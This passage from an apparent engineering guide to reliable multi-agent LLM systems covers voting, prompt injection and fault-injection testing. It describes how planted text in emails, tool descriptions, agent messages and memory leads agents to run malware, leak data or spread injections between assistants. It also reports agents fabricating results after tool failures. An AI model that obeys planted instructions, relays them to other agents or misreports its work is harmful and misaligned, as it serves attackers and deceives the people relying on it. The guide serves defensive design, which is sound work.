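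The malicious agents in this test were mostly just weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo beside GPT-4o-mini, and they often answered correctly. Before any discussion, 44 of the 70 answers in that network (62.9%) were right. The one strong agent gave at most ten of these, so the six malicious agents got at least 34 of their 60 answers right. The test also had only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. On the safety questions, the result depended heavily on how the agents were connected, and a star network with a malicious agent at the centre got only one of ten right.

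They then built a voting scheme that picks the answer with the highest average confidence. In the more successful version, a classifier estimates each agent's confidence from its internal activations. With one right agent and six wrong ones in a fully connected network, every agent ended up with the right answer. The classifier had learned from examples which answers were correct, so it did the checking and the number of votes hardly mattered. It also needs access to every agent's internal activations, which an attacker would not allow.

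The other version asks each agent how confident it is. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested such a confidence-weighted scheme on seven agents, one of which always gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence. On 30 common-sense questions in a fully connected network, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69% to 14%.

In Lee and colleagues' own scheme, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores the sender's claimed confidence. It discards a few of the lowest-scoring answers, if they score below its own, then uses the rest to revise its answer. Average accuracy in the same test stayed at 69.5%. On 100 harder mathematics problems, it went from 53.7% to 54.1%, while the older scheme lowered it from 52.7% to 42.3%. These results show that the method limits the harm from a lying agent, but it barely improved the answers. The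 four strong agents began the mathematics test at 81% and finished at 78%, so one of them working alone would have done about as well, without the extra model calls. The method also relies on each receiver's judgment, so receivers that share the liar's mistake will give the wrong answer a high score.

### Choosing between a vote, another kind of checker and one good agent

If a program can check the answer, one agent and the check are better than a vote. The check might be tests for code, a database query for a refund, or a scan for the pumps. Additional agents can then supply more candidate answers to check. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, so picking answers with a perfect check would have beaten the best model by about eight points. The vote scored six points below that model.

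When answers can't be checked directly, a vote among models of similar accuracy, preferably from different families, is worth trying. The builder should compare the vote with the best single model, chosen on separate questions, using graded questions from the task itself. With 300 questions, a difference of two points could easily be chance. If one model is clearly ahead, or the possible gain from voting by Chen's formula is smaller than the cost of the extra calls, the builder should use the best model alone.

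A vote can also show which answers need a closer look. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items in the first dataset, and 90.9% of those answers were right. When they disagreed, the majority was right only about 63% of the time. A person who reviewed every item with any disagreement would check two-thirds of the items and see nine-tenths of the panel's errors. This review would miss the unanimous errors, so unanimity isn't enough to justify an irreversible action.

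A disagreement also shows where to look for evidence. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, find the step where the agents' reasoning diverges and have another model compare the arguments at that step. Across four kinds of team and four benchmarks, this was about three points more accurate than a majority vote. On one set of school mathematics problems, it found the right answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. The models were small, and the comparison still depends on one model's judgment. If the agents disagree about what a stock record contains, the client can read the record to settle it.

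Some decisions need agreement more than accuracy, such as choosing between two equally good suppliers. A fixed rule in ordinary code is enough for these. When agents do vote, they should vote only on the decision, and a single client should then carry it out under one idempotency key. Otherwise, nine agents that agree to order pumps may place nine orders.

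## Handling returned text that an attacker may have written

Suppose someone emails the warehouse a delivery note and adds, in white type at the bottom, a sentence addressed to any AI that reads it. When the ordering agent searches the mailbox for deliveries, the mail tool returns the note, and the model may follow the added sentence. This is a prompt injection, text that an attacker places in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A vote among nine agents gives little protection, because all nine may follow the sentence if they read the same note.

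### What encryption and signatures leave open

"The network is secure" is also on the list of fallacies, and engineers have good defenses for it. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or changing a message in transit, and a signature shows who sent it. Both can work perfectly in the delivery note example without stopping the attacker, who needs no access to the network because anyone can send the company an email. The mail server is genuine, and the tool returns exactly the email that arrived. Deutsch's proposed ninth fallacy, about trusting the other party, comes closer to the problem, but the mail tool is trustworthy too, and the danger comes from the third person who wrote the email.

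Most software would store the sentence without harm. A program that saves an email in a database, for example, can send the command and the email's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) explains that the model processes the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside content in one context window (all the text it reads at once), and may mistake data for instructions. The client can put markers around a tool's result and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. But the model has only been trained to respect such markers, so it can still follow instructions inside them.

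### How the planted text gets in

Attackers most often reach the model through a tool's result. The attacker plants instructions somewhere outsiders can write, such as a product review or an email. Later, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, the agent calls a tool that returns the planted text, and the client adds it to the model's input. If the model follows the instructions, it writes a tool call that serves the attacker, and the client carries it out with the user's permissions.

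An attacker can also reach the model through a tool's description. The client puts the descriptions of all available tools into the model's input before the model calls any of them, so a malicious server can influence an agent that never uses its tool. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* cites an attack called ToolHijacker, which adds malicious tool documents to a library so that agents choose the attacker's tool. A checksum does help a little here, because the client can store one for each description that a person has approved and ask for approval again if the description changes.

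Messages from other agents are a third route. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) also lists an agent's saved memory, since an instruction planted there can reappear in a later, unrelated task.

Agents are more likely to follow injected instructions in some locations than in others. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed identical instructions in 36 kinds of location and counted only the runs in which the agent had read them. In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed the instructions 2.6 times as often on average when they were in a README or TODO file as when they were in a code or data file. For one attack, the rate was 79% in a README and 28% in a data file, while an instruction to delete files failed in every location. Real README files contain instructions for developers, so it is reasonable for the model to give them more weight, which makes this tendency hard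 to remove.

In the tool-use tests, GPT-5.4 explicitly refused only a third of the injections that failed and ignored the rest. An operator who looks for attacks by counting refusals would therefore miss most of them.

### Why a colleague is harder to doubt than a web page

Suppose the inventory agent reads the delivery note, follows the planted sentence, and asks the ordering agent to buy 400 pumps from a new supplier. The ordering agent receives a well-formed request from a known agent, with a valid signature and none of the attacker's wording. The attacker never had to touch the channel between the two agents because, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out, the compromised agent itself becomes the relay.

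According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), agents often treat each other's messages as trusted analysis, plans or approvals. The receiving agent may also have more power than the sender. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a less privileged component gets a more privileged one to misuse its authority.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared three routes for the same attack on 18 models from mid-2025. The attacker wanted an agent to install malware on the computer it was running on.

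| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| The attacker types the request to the agent | 17 of 18 |
| The agent reads a document with hidden text | 15 of 18 |
| One agent reads the document and asks a second agent to run the command | 18 of 18 |

Three models resisted the command in the document but ran it when another agent sent it. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, which may be true, but this test is weak evidence for it. The second agent's only job was to execute the instructions it received, so it may have obeyed because of that role rather than because it trusted the other agent. A model also counted as vulnerable if a single run out of as many as 18 succeeded, so the table doesn't show how often the attacks worked. This setup is common, and it is a risk for builders whatever the cause. If an agent runs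 whatever another agent sends it, an attacker who can manipulate any agent upstream may be able to make it run harmful commands.

### When an injection spreads

Injected text can also include an instruction to pass it on to other agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, a widely available framework for personal agents, with five models and 2,250 trials. The attack had to get an agent to write the text into its own startup file, act on it after a restart, and send it to other agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the overall success rate as 63%. Some agents refused to edit the file, but no agent removed the text once it was there.

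An attack can spread between agents that are not in direct contact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, each with an assistant that had its own private memory. The assistants could not message each other, but their users exchanged reports and other files. Each run began with one poisoned document containing instructions for the assistant to remember the attacker's goal and to send every document it later wrote through the attacker's web service, which added a fresh copy of the attack. The researchers ran each group twice with each model.

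| Model | Assistants that took on the attacker's goal | Runs in which the attack made at least two hops | At least four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

The first hop goes from the poisoned document to an assistant, and each later hop goes to another assistant through a new document. Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the estimated chance that a chain continued from one hop to the next was 0.71, so the share of chains still going halved about every two hops.

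An assistant that read an infected document took on the goal 69–100% of the time, depending on the model. Most of the resistance came at the writing stage, where infected assistants often left the attack out of what they wrote next. In larger groups of 30, each assistant infected early passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and an outbreak grows when that number is above 1. In one of these runs, one document kept infecting readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory therefore doesn't end an outbreak while infected files still circulate.

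These conditions are close to ideal for an attacker. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the assistants in a group used the same model. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. The attack also needs assistants that can send files to any address on the internet, which OpenClaw allows by default. Without the outside service, an assistant has to copy the attack from memory, and the copy loses detail at every hop.

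The evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), ideas that spread among agents by persuasion did not spread to agents that the researchers had explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. An agent in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) refused every attempt to make it broadcast planted instructions, though this was one case study and the attempts were fairly conspicuous. The most specific written warning reduced AgentWorm's success rate only from 65% to 37%. Running agents in temporary sandboxes, where they couldn't change the startup file, reduced it to zero. A warning is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but a builder shouldn't rely on it.

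### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on attacks so that it learns to ignore them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find successful attacks by practising against defending models, which improve as it does. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that the attacking model found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In one test, it got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to change its prices and cancel other customers' orders.

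OpenAI uses the results in training, and The Decoder reports six times fewer failures on direct prompt injections for GPT-5.6 Sol. "Direct" usually means that the attacker writes to the model, so the figure is weaker evidence about text planted in a web page or an email. The builder only has to choose a model trained this way, but can't inspect or extend the training. The training also doesn't guarantee protection, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

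### Filtering the input

A filter, usually a second model, inspects text before the agent reads it or saves it to memory. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an off-the-shelf classifier looked for memories containing instructions that seemed to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless ones. Nobody had tuned the attack to evade the classifier, so the perfect detection rate is probably optimistic.

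Filtering returned text can help even when the attack in it would have failed anyway. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, planted a fake approval in a document that one agent summarised for a second, the validator. The fake approval never led the validator to approve an unsafe task, but it made the validator so cautious that it also blocked about half of the legitimate tasks. A filter that removed such claims reduced this to 7% but required one more model call per task. With the filter, the validator also approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, though a later check stopped them.

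A filter that looks for instructions will miss an attack that only changes a value. Suppose an email contains an otherwise normal invoice with the attacker's bank account number on it. The agent may pay the invoice even if it has identified the email as external. *MetaPI* (2026) found this pattern in its test cases and recommends checking the requested action and its arguments as well as the text.

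### Attackers who adapt

Unlike electrical noise, an attacker can study a defence and look for a way around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) did this systematically with defences against jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its own rules) and prompt injections. Its attacks used gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, random search and human-guided exploration, and got past all 12 defences tested, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). A separate study bypassed all eight defences it tried.

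Guo and colleagues tested three standard attack templates against GPT-5.4 on 30 cases, and all of them failed. They then attacked it with a small model they had trained to write injections by practising only on the much older GPT-4o. This model's attacks succeeded in 33% of the same cases, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. An evaluation that used only the templates would have rated GPT-5.4 as immune.

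A builder therefore can't judge how safe a model is from any single current rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* put the success rate of targeted attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model in late 2025, at more than 30%. Such figures depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, because small chances add up over many attempts, as they do for timeouts over many calls. If attempts were independent, an attack that succeeds 4% of the time would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 98% chance in a hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has resisted an attack will often resist it again, so the chance usually rises more slowly. But an attacker who can send the company a hundred emails gets a hundred attempts. When a developer publishes an injection rate, a buyer should check the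 number of attempts, whether the attacker could adapt, and whether the test included the safeguards around the model.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Training and filters both depend on a model recognising an attack. CaMeL, a design published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, instead limits what an attack can do if no model recognises it. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, it builds on an earlier proposal by Simon Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. For a request to pay the invoice a supplier sent yesterday, it would work like this:

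1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and gives the email to the reading model. This model has no tools and can only return the values.
3. The interpreter stores each value with a tag recording where it came from and who may see it.
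4. Before the payment, a policy checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

A sentence planted in the email can't add a step, because the planning model has already written the program and never reads the email. The sentence can still make the reading model return the wrong account number. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so the last two steps are needed. The policy might allow an account number from an email only if it matches the one in the supplier's record.

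The design suits tasks whose steps follow from the request, but works poorly for tasks such as "do whatever the supplier's email asks", where the plan depends on the untrusted text. Someone also has to write a policy for every important tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and that some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

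Safin and colleagues measured what a policy check contributes on its own. In their pipeline of four agents, they replaced the validator with a compromised version that forged approvals. Without protection, all of the unsafe tasks went through. None did when the last agent required a signed approval for the specific task and also checked a separate policy. When the researchers gave the attacker the signing key, the policy check alone still stopped every unsafe task, but the signature check alone stopped none. They conclude that a signature establishes where an approval came from, not whether the task is permitted.

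The perfect score should be interpreted cautiously because the first version of the policy contained the right answers. But a second version, a hand-written list of which actions were allowed on which records, blocked the same tasks. However, the same group wrote the tasks and the list, which had to cover only 13 types of action. A real company has many more types, and its list will have gaps.

### Limiting which powers an agent combines

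Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If an email assistant reads messages from strangers, has access to the whole inbox and sends replies, a planted instruction can make it collect private emails and forward them. The builder can remove one of these three capabilities by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, giving it no private data, or having a person confirm each reply. An agent that needs all three requires human approval or some other reliable check.

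An agent that follows the rule either loses an ability or needs people to spend time on approvals. Meta claims that the rule reduces the severity of attacks "deterministically". That is fair for the theft of private data, because an agent without C can't send the data anywhere. The rule is a design rule with no measured success rate, and it doesn't prevent lesser harms. For example, an agent that has no private data can still give its user a summary written to suit the attacker.

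A team of agents can break the rule without anyone noticing. Suppose the inventory agent reads suppliers' emails and has no other powers, while the ordering agent has access to the company's account and can place orders. Each agent satisfies the rule when considered alone. But if the inventory agent passes on text from the emails, the ordering agent is also processing untrustworthy input, and so has all three properties. The builder therefore has to apply the rule to everything that can reach an agent, including what other agents have read.

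### Narrow messages, firm limits and approval

Typed fields can limit what the two agents can send each other. If the client accepts only a whole number from 0 to 499 as a stock count, the message can carry about nine bits of information, roughly one character of text, which is too little for an instruction. A free-text field, like the one for unresolved problems in the stock message from the section on handovers, removes this limit, and an attacker could put instructions in it. The client can send that field to a person instead of the ordering agent, but the agent then loses an explanation that it might have needed.

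A number that can't contain an instruction can still be false. If an attacker makes the inventory agent report zero pumps, the ordering agent may order hundreds of unneeded ones. So the system also needs to limit the action itself. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent with a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, and sets rules that limit the damage. If the client allows refunds of up to $50 and at most 20 a day, an attacker can obtain no more than $1,000 a day, even if the injection succeeds. These limits are easy to add and don't depend on detecting the attack, but legitimate larger refunds have to wait.

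Human approval is most useful for those larger refunds. Meta warns that users may confirm a warning without reading it, which is likely if an agent asks for permission fifty times a day. CaMeL's tags could reduce the number of approval prompts by letting the client ask only when an action is consequential and one of its arguments came from an untrusted source. The client should show the approver that source next to the exact request. A summary by the agent isn't enough, because the attacker may have influenced it too.

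### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's own AI tools contributed to the theft. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer worked with. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and sent a coding test that contained malware.

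On 20 October, the attackers used this second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

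People disagree about how much the AI tool mattered in the Binance hack. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack differed from others because it used the victim's own AI. In Segal's view, the other steps were conventional and none needed a model, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permission. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, puts AI at the centre. The headline attributes the hack to employees' "vibe coding", or having an AI write software with little human checking.

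Segal's account fits the published timeline better. The first two break-ins relied on an engineer running software from a stranger, which can also happen to someone who writes all their code by hand. The AI tool appears at only one step, but that step was important because it helped the attackers get from an engineer's laptop to the developers' machines.

Neither Constantin nor Segal explains how the attackers used the tool, so the theft isn't evidence of a successful prompt injection. The attackers may have given the tool instructions from the engineer's computer. The requests would then have come from a real employee's account, and there would have been no planted text for a filter to detect. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. If the tool had needed other employees'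 approval to reach their machines, the attackers would have had to find another way in.

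## Testing with injected faults and deciding whether the system is reliable enough

A builder who has set up timeouts, keys, checks and limits still has to test whether they work. Testing the agent with working tools won't show this, because most of that code runs only after a failure. If one call in 10,000 loses its confirmation, a test suite that makes 1,000 calls has about a 90% chance of never losing one. An agent that pays twice whenever a confirmation goes missing could therefore pass every test.

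Fault injection means causing failures on purpose, at known points, to see how a system responds. As *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains, many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system. Some companies also inject faults into production systems, a practice called chaos engineering. An agent that moves money should first be tested with injected faults in a copy of the system that uses a simulated bank.

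### Building a fault test

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop, and the builder wants to know what it does when a confirmation never arrives.

1. Choose the fault. The classical list of failures supplies candidates, and the fault mix from MCP bug reports gives a rough idea of which are common. It also helps to start from the outcome to avoid, here a customer who receives two refunds, and ask which failure could cause it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) judges that this way of choosing faults carries over from tests of distributed databases.
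2. Place it at a known step. "The third call" is a poor choice because agents take different routes through a task. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* instead specifies a tool and part of its arguments, and the fault fires on the first call that matches. The builder also has to decide whether the fault comes before or after the refund goes through.
3. Fix how long it lasts. In the same study, a timeout clears on half of all retries, while a denied permission never clears.
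4. Run the same tasks without the fault. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, inject a fault into a task only after the same agent has solved it with working tools. Otherwise a failure may only show that the task was too hard.
5. Confirm that the fault fired. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the agent never made the targeted call in 118 of 2,100 runs. The builder should count such runs separately, since the agent did not survive a fault it never met.
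6. Score the final state of the world, using a program that reads the simulated bank's records.

The last step should include a count of effects. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) records every operation at the target, separately from the agent's own log. When an agent updated a ticket twice, the ticket could still end up with the correct value, and only this record showed the repeat. Similarly, an order marked "refunded" looks the same whether the customer received a $40 refund once or twice.

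### What three test methods inject and find

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injects faults at random. Two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, worked through 20 tasks such as booking flights and processing orders. In the runs with faults, about one in six tool calls met a timeout, a rate limit, a partial response, stale data or a changed data format. Gupta also reworded the instructions, and scored each run by its final state. Success fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, but this headline result comes from the rewording, not from the faults. In separate runs with only one kind of fault each, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts and 75 of 80 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits are the most damaging fault, but a gap of four runs could easily be chance.

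*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) controls the comparison more tightly. The software runs an agent with its real tools and saves every response, then reruns the task using the saved responses with one of them changed. If the agent makes a call it did not make in the first run, that call goes to the live tool. After the builder makes a change, the software can repeat the run with the same fault.

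The suite has 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve kinds of fault. The scenarios fall into three groups based on how visible the fault is to the agent. Five agent configurations each passed between 77 and 105 scenarios.

| Group | Faults | All five agents | Best (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Worst (Llama 3.3 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool execution | Timeout, server error, denied permission, changed field names | 184 of 200 | 39 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
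| Data quality | Out-of-date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results | 95 of 200 | 29 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Security | Planted instructions, poisoned tool descriptions, false claims, requests to leak data | 184 of 200 | 37 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

In one data-quality scenario, the user asked for India's current population. The tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year beside it, and three of the five agents reported it as current. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and describe the findings as a hypothesis, but the gap between the groups is very large.

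Their test of automatic retries shows why the length of a fault matters. With retries, the Llama agent passed all ten timeout scenarios and all ten denied-permission scenarios, up from three in each case. A real denial rarely disappears on the second try, but here it apparently did, because the fault-injection software changes only one response. A test like this overstates how much retries help with lasting faults. Retries did not help with out-of-date data, where the agent passed three scenarios with them and four without.

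*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compares ways for an orchestrator, the software that runs an agent's loop, to recover from failures. The "self-healing" orchestrator classifies each failure, chooses a matching remedy and verifies the result. On 100 simulated tasks with detectable faults, it succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for replanning from scratch. No strategy returned a wrong answer undetected.

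Babu and Agrawal then ran a separate test in which tools returned plausible wrong values and no error. Without a verifier, every strategy let wrong answers through in 13.2–17.6% of completed tasks, while none did with one. In the test with detectable faults, however, removing the verifier left success at 99.3% and cut the average number of calls per task from 3.3 to 2.3, so a builder who ran only that test would have good reason to remove the verifier.

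The perfect score is weak evidence about verifiers in general, because the planted errors followed a few templates. In a small test with a live model, 30 of 30 runs succeeded with the verifier and 29 of 30 without it.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released up to mid-2026 and found that most handled injected tool failures such as timeouts almost perfectly. Such tests are therefore less informative for newer models, but faults without an error message still reveal differences between them. In a test by He and colleagues, an airline's tool reported a successful flight change but left the reservation unchanged, and agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation back before using the report in all 29 of its runs, and relied on the false report once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never read the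 reservation back in its 30 runs and relied on the false report every time.

The setup also affected the results. In a follow-up with four of the five models, the researchers removed a cue that led agents to read the reservation back, and the number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. Published results are therefore a poor substitute for testing a model with the prompts and tools it will use.

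### Comparing fault-free runs with each other

An agent can finish the same task differently each time, even when nothing fails. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After an injected timeout, 59.6% of runs matched a fault-free run. The timeout's effect was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, but without the fault-free comparison it would seem to have changed the outcome in 40% of runs. Only removing a tool clearly did harm, lowering the match rate to 39.9%.

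The builder should therefore run the agent several times without injected faults and measure how much the results vary before attributing any difference to a fault. These repeated runs are needed even when the model's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) is set to zero. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting where they could, and agents still often solved a task on one run and failed it on the next.

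Rabanser and colleagues express the effect of faults as a ratio:

R = min(success rate with faults / success rate without faults, 1)

An agent that falls from 50% to 45% gets the same score, 0.9, as one that falls from 100% to 90%. The ratio is useful for comparing how well agents withstand faults, but anyone choosing an agent also needs the two rates.

### Measures to report

A single success rate combines failures that have very different consequences. For the refund agent, the results should include at least these measures.

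| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Correct result | The bank shows the right refund, and the agent reports it accurately |
| Honest failure | The agent reports that it could not make or confirm the refund |
| Fabrication | The agent states a refund, amount or reference number that is wrong or that no tool result supports |
| Duplicate effects | The bank shows more than one refund for one request |
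| Success on all k attempts | The agent gets the same task right every time in k runs |

Agents with similar success rates can fail in different ways. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, DeepSeek-V4 recovered correctly in 67.6% of runs with faults and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%. But Haiku fabricated an answer in 19.0% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

Grading should compare answers with known facts where possible. In that study, two model judges agreed closely when they graded answers against the correct ones (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Their agreement fell to 0.58 when they labelled the agent's behaviour, for example as a "retry loop".

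Xu's results are a reason to count unresolved outcomes as well as duplicates. In tests with crashes and replayed requests, simpler systems repeated the action in 117 of 200 runs, while a system with saved records, keys and checks never did. When Xu turned off the checks after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes after the action, the system couldn't determine whether the action had happened. A shop with this problem couldn't tell customers whether they had received their money.

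The last measure in the table is the average over tasks of pᵏ, where p is the agent's chance of success on a task and k is the number of runs in a row that must succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. The first has a 90% chance on every task, so it gets a task right five times in a row only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. The second always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so its average for five runs is still 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage because the builder can identify the tasks it fails and send them to a person.

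### How many runs are enough

Suppose the builder wants to show that the agent makes a wrong refund less than once in 1,000 requests. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 runs without a failure are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, n runs without a failure put the rate below about 3/n at that confidence. If one run fails, the builder needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

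The word "independent" matters a great deal here. A hundred runs of one task mostly measure the agent's performance on that task. The formula for effective votes among correlated models also applies to repeated runs. If N runs consist of m repeats of each task, and the outcomes of two runs of the same task have correlation ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 30 tasks, 100 repeats of each and a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 runs are worth about 98. More repeats can't raise this above 100. Xu points out that 1,000 of the study's fault-free runs came from only six cases, so they don't amount to 1,000 cases.

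New tasks also reveal problems that repeating the same tasks can't. If 5% of refund requests involve a currency the agent handles wrongly, 30 randomly chosen tasks have a 21% chance of including no such request, however often the builder repeats each task.

Injecting faults can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to test for a rare problem. Suppose 1% of refunds lose their confirmation. If the agent issues a duplicate in fewer than 10% of those cases, lost confirmations will cause duplicates in fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds. Twenty-nine independent runs with the injected fault and no duplicate are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%. The 1 in 1,000 figure depends on the 1% estimate being right and covers only duplicates caused by lost confirmations.

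### Auditing live runs for silent errors

Even a good test suite covers only the faults its designers thought of. Live monitoring catches some of the others, but an error log can't contain silent errors, which nothing reports. To estimate how common they are, someone has to check a random sample of apparently successful runs against outside evidence.

Suppose the agent reports 20,000 successful refunds in a month. An auditor picks 500 at random and compares the bank's records with each customer's original request. Four are wrong, or 0.8%, which suggests about 160 wrong refunds in total. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2%, or 40 to 410 refunds. If the auditor had found none, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%.

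The auditor should judge each case before reading the agent's closing message, which can mislead people as well as model judges. Mixing in a few refunds known to be wrong shows how many errors the auditor misses.

An auditor can use a detector that flags suspicious runs to focus on likely errors, as long as they also sample the rest. Suppose the detector flags 2,000 of the 20,000 refunds, and the auditor checks 250 from each group. If 10 of the flagged refunds checked are wrong, there are probably about 80 errors in that group. If only one of the unflagged refunds checked is wrong, that represents about 72 errors among the 18,000 unflagged refunds. Checking only the flagged refunds would miss nearly half of the errors.

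The same method works for large refunds, which should have a higher sampling rate because they can cost more. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average error rate can hide most of the risk.

### Deciding on a limit

The builder should set the acceptable limits before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to accept whatever the agent achieves. Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum scores for moving an agent from a trial to live use, with stricter requirements for agents that act without review. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but it shouldn't issue refunds alone. In the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

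Different failures need different limits. A shop might accept failures that the agent reports in 5% of requests, since a person can deal with those, but duplicate refunds in no more than 1 in 1,000. If the test is too small to show that duplicates stay within that limit, the shop can lower the maximum refund or require approval until it has more evidence.

### A reviewer's checklist for a refund tool

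The table applies the remedies to one call, a $40 refund. The numbers are examples. A reviewer should ask to see the result of each test as well as the design.

| Item | What the reviewer should find | Fault to inject |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The client waits 8 seconds, based on past response times, then records the outcome as "unknown" | Delay the response by 20 seconds |
| Owner of retries | Only the client retries, with at most three attempts, and the payment library's own retries are off | Make every call fail, and count the requests that reach the server |
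| Key | The client creates one key for each refund decision, saves it before sending the request, and reuses it after a restart | Make the refund, drop the confirmation and restart the agent, then count the refunds |
| Postcondition | The bank's records show exactly one refund of $40 for this order, to the customer who paid | Report success without making the refund |
| Content check | The client compares the amount and currency with the original charge, less any earlier refunds | Change the amount in the order lookup from $40 to $400 |
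| Permitted powers | The tool pays only to the original card, up to $50 at a time and 20 times a day, and a person approves anything larger | Add a line to the customer's message asking for payment to another card |
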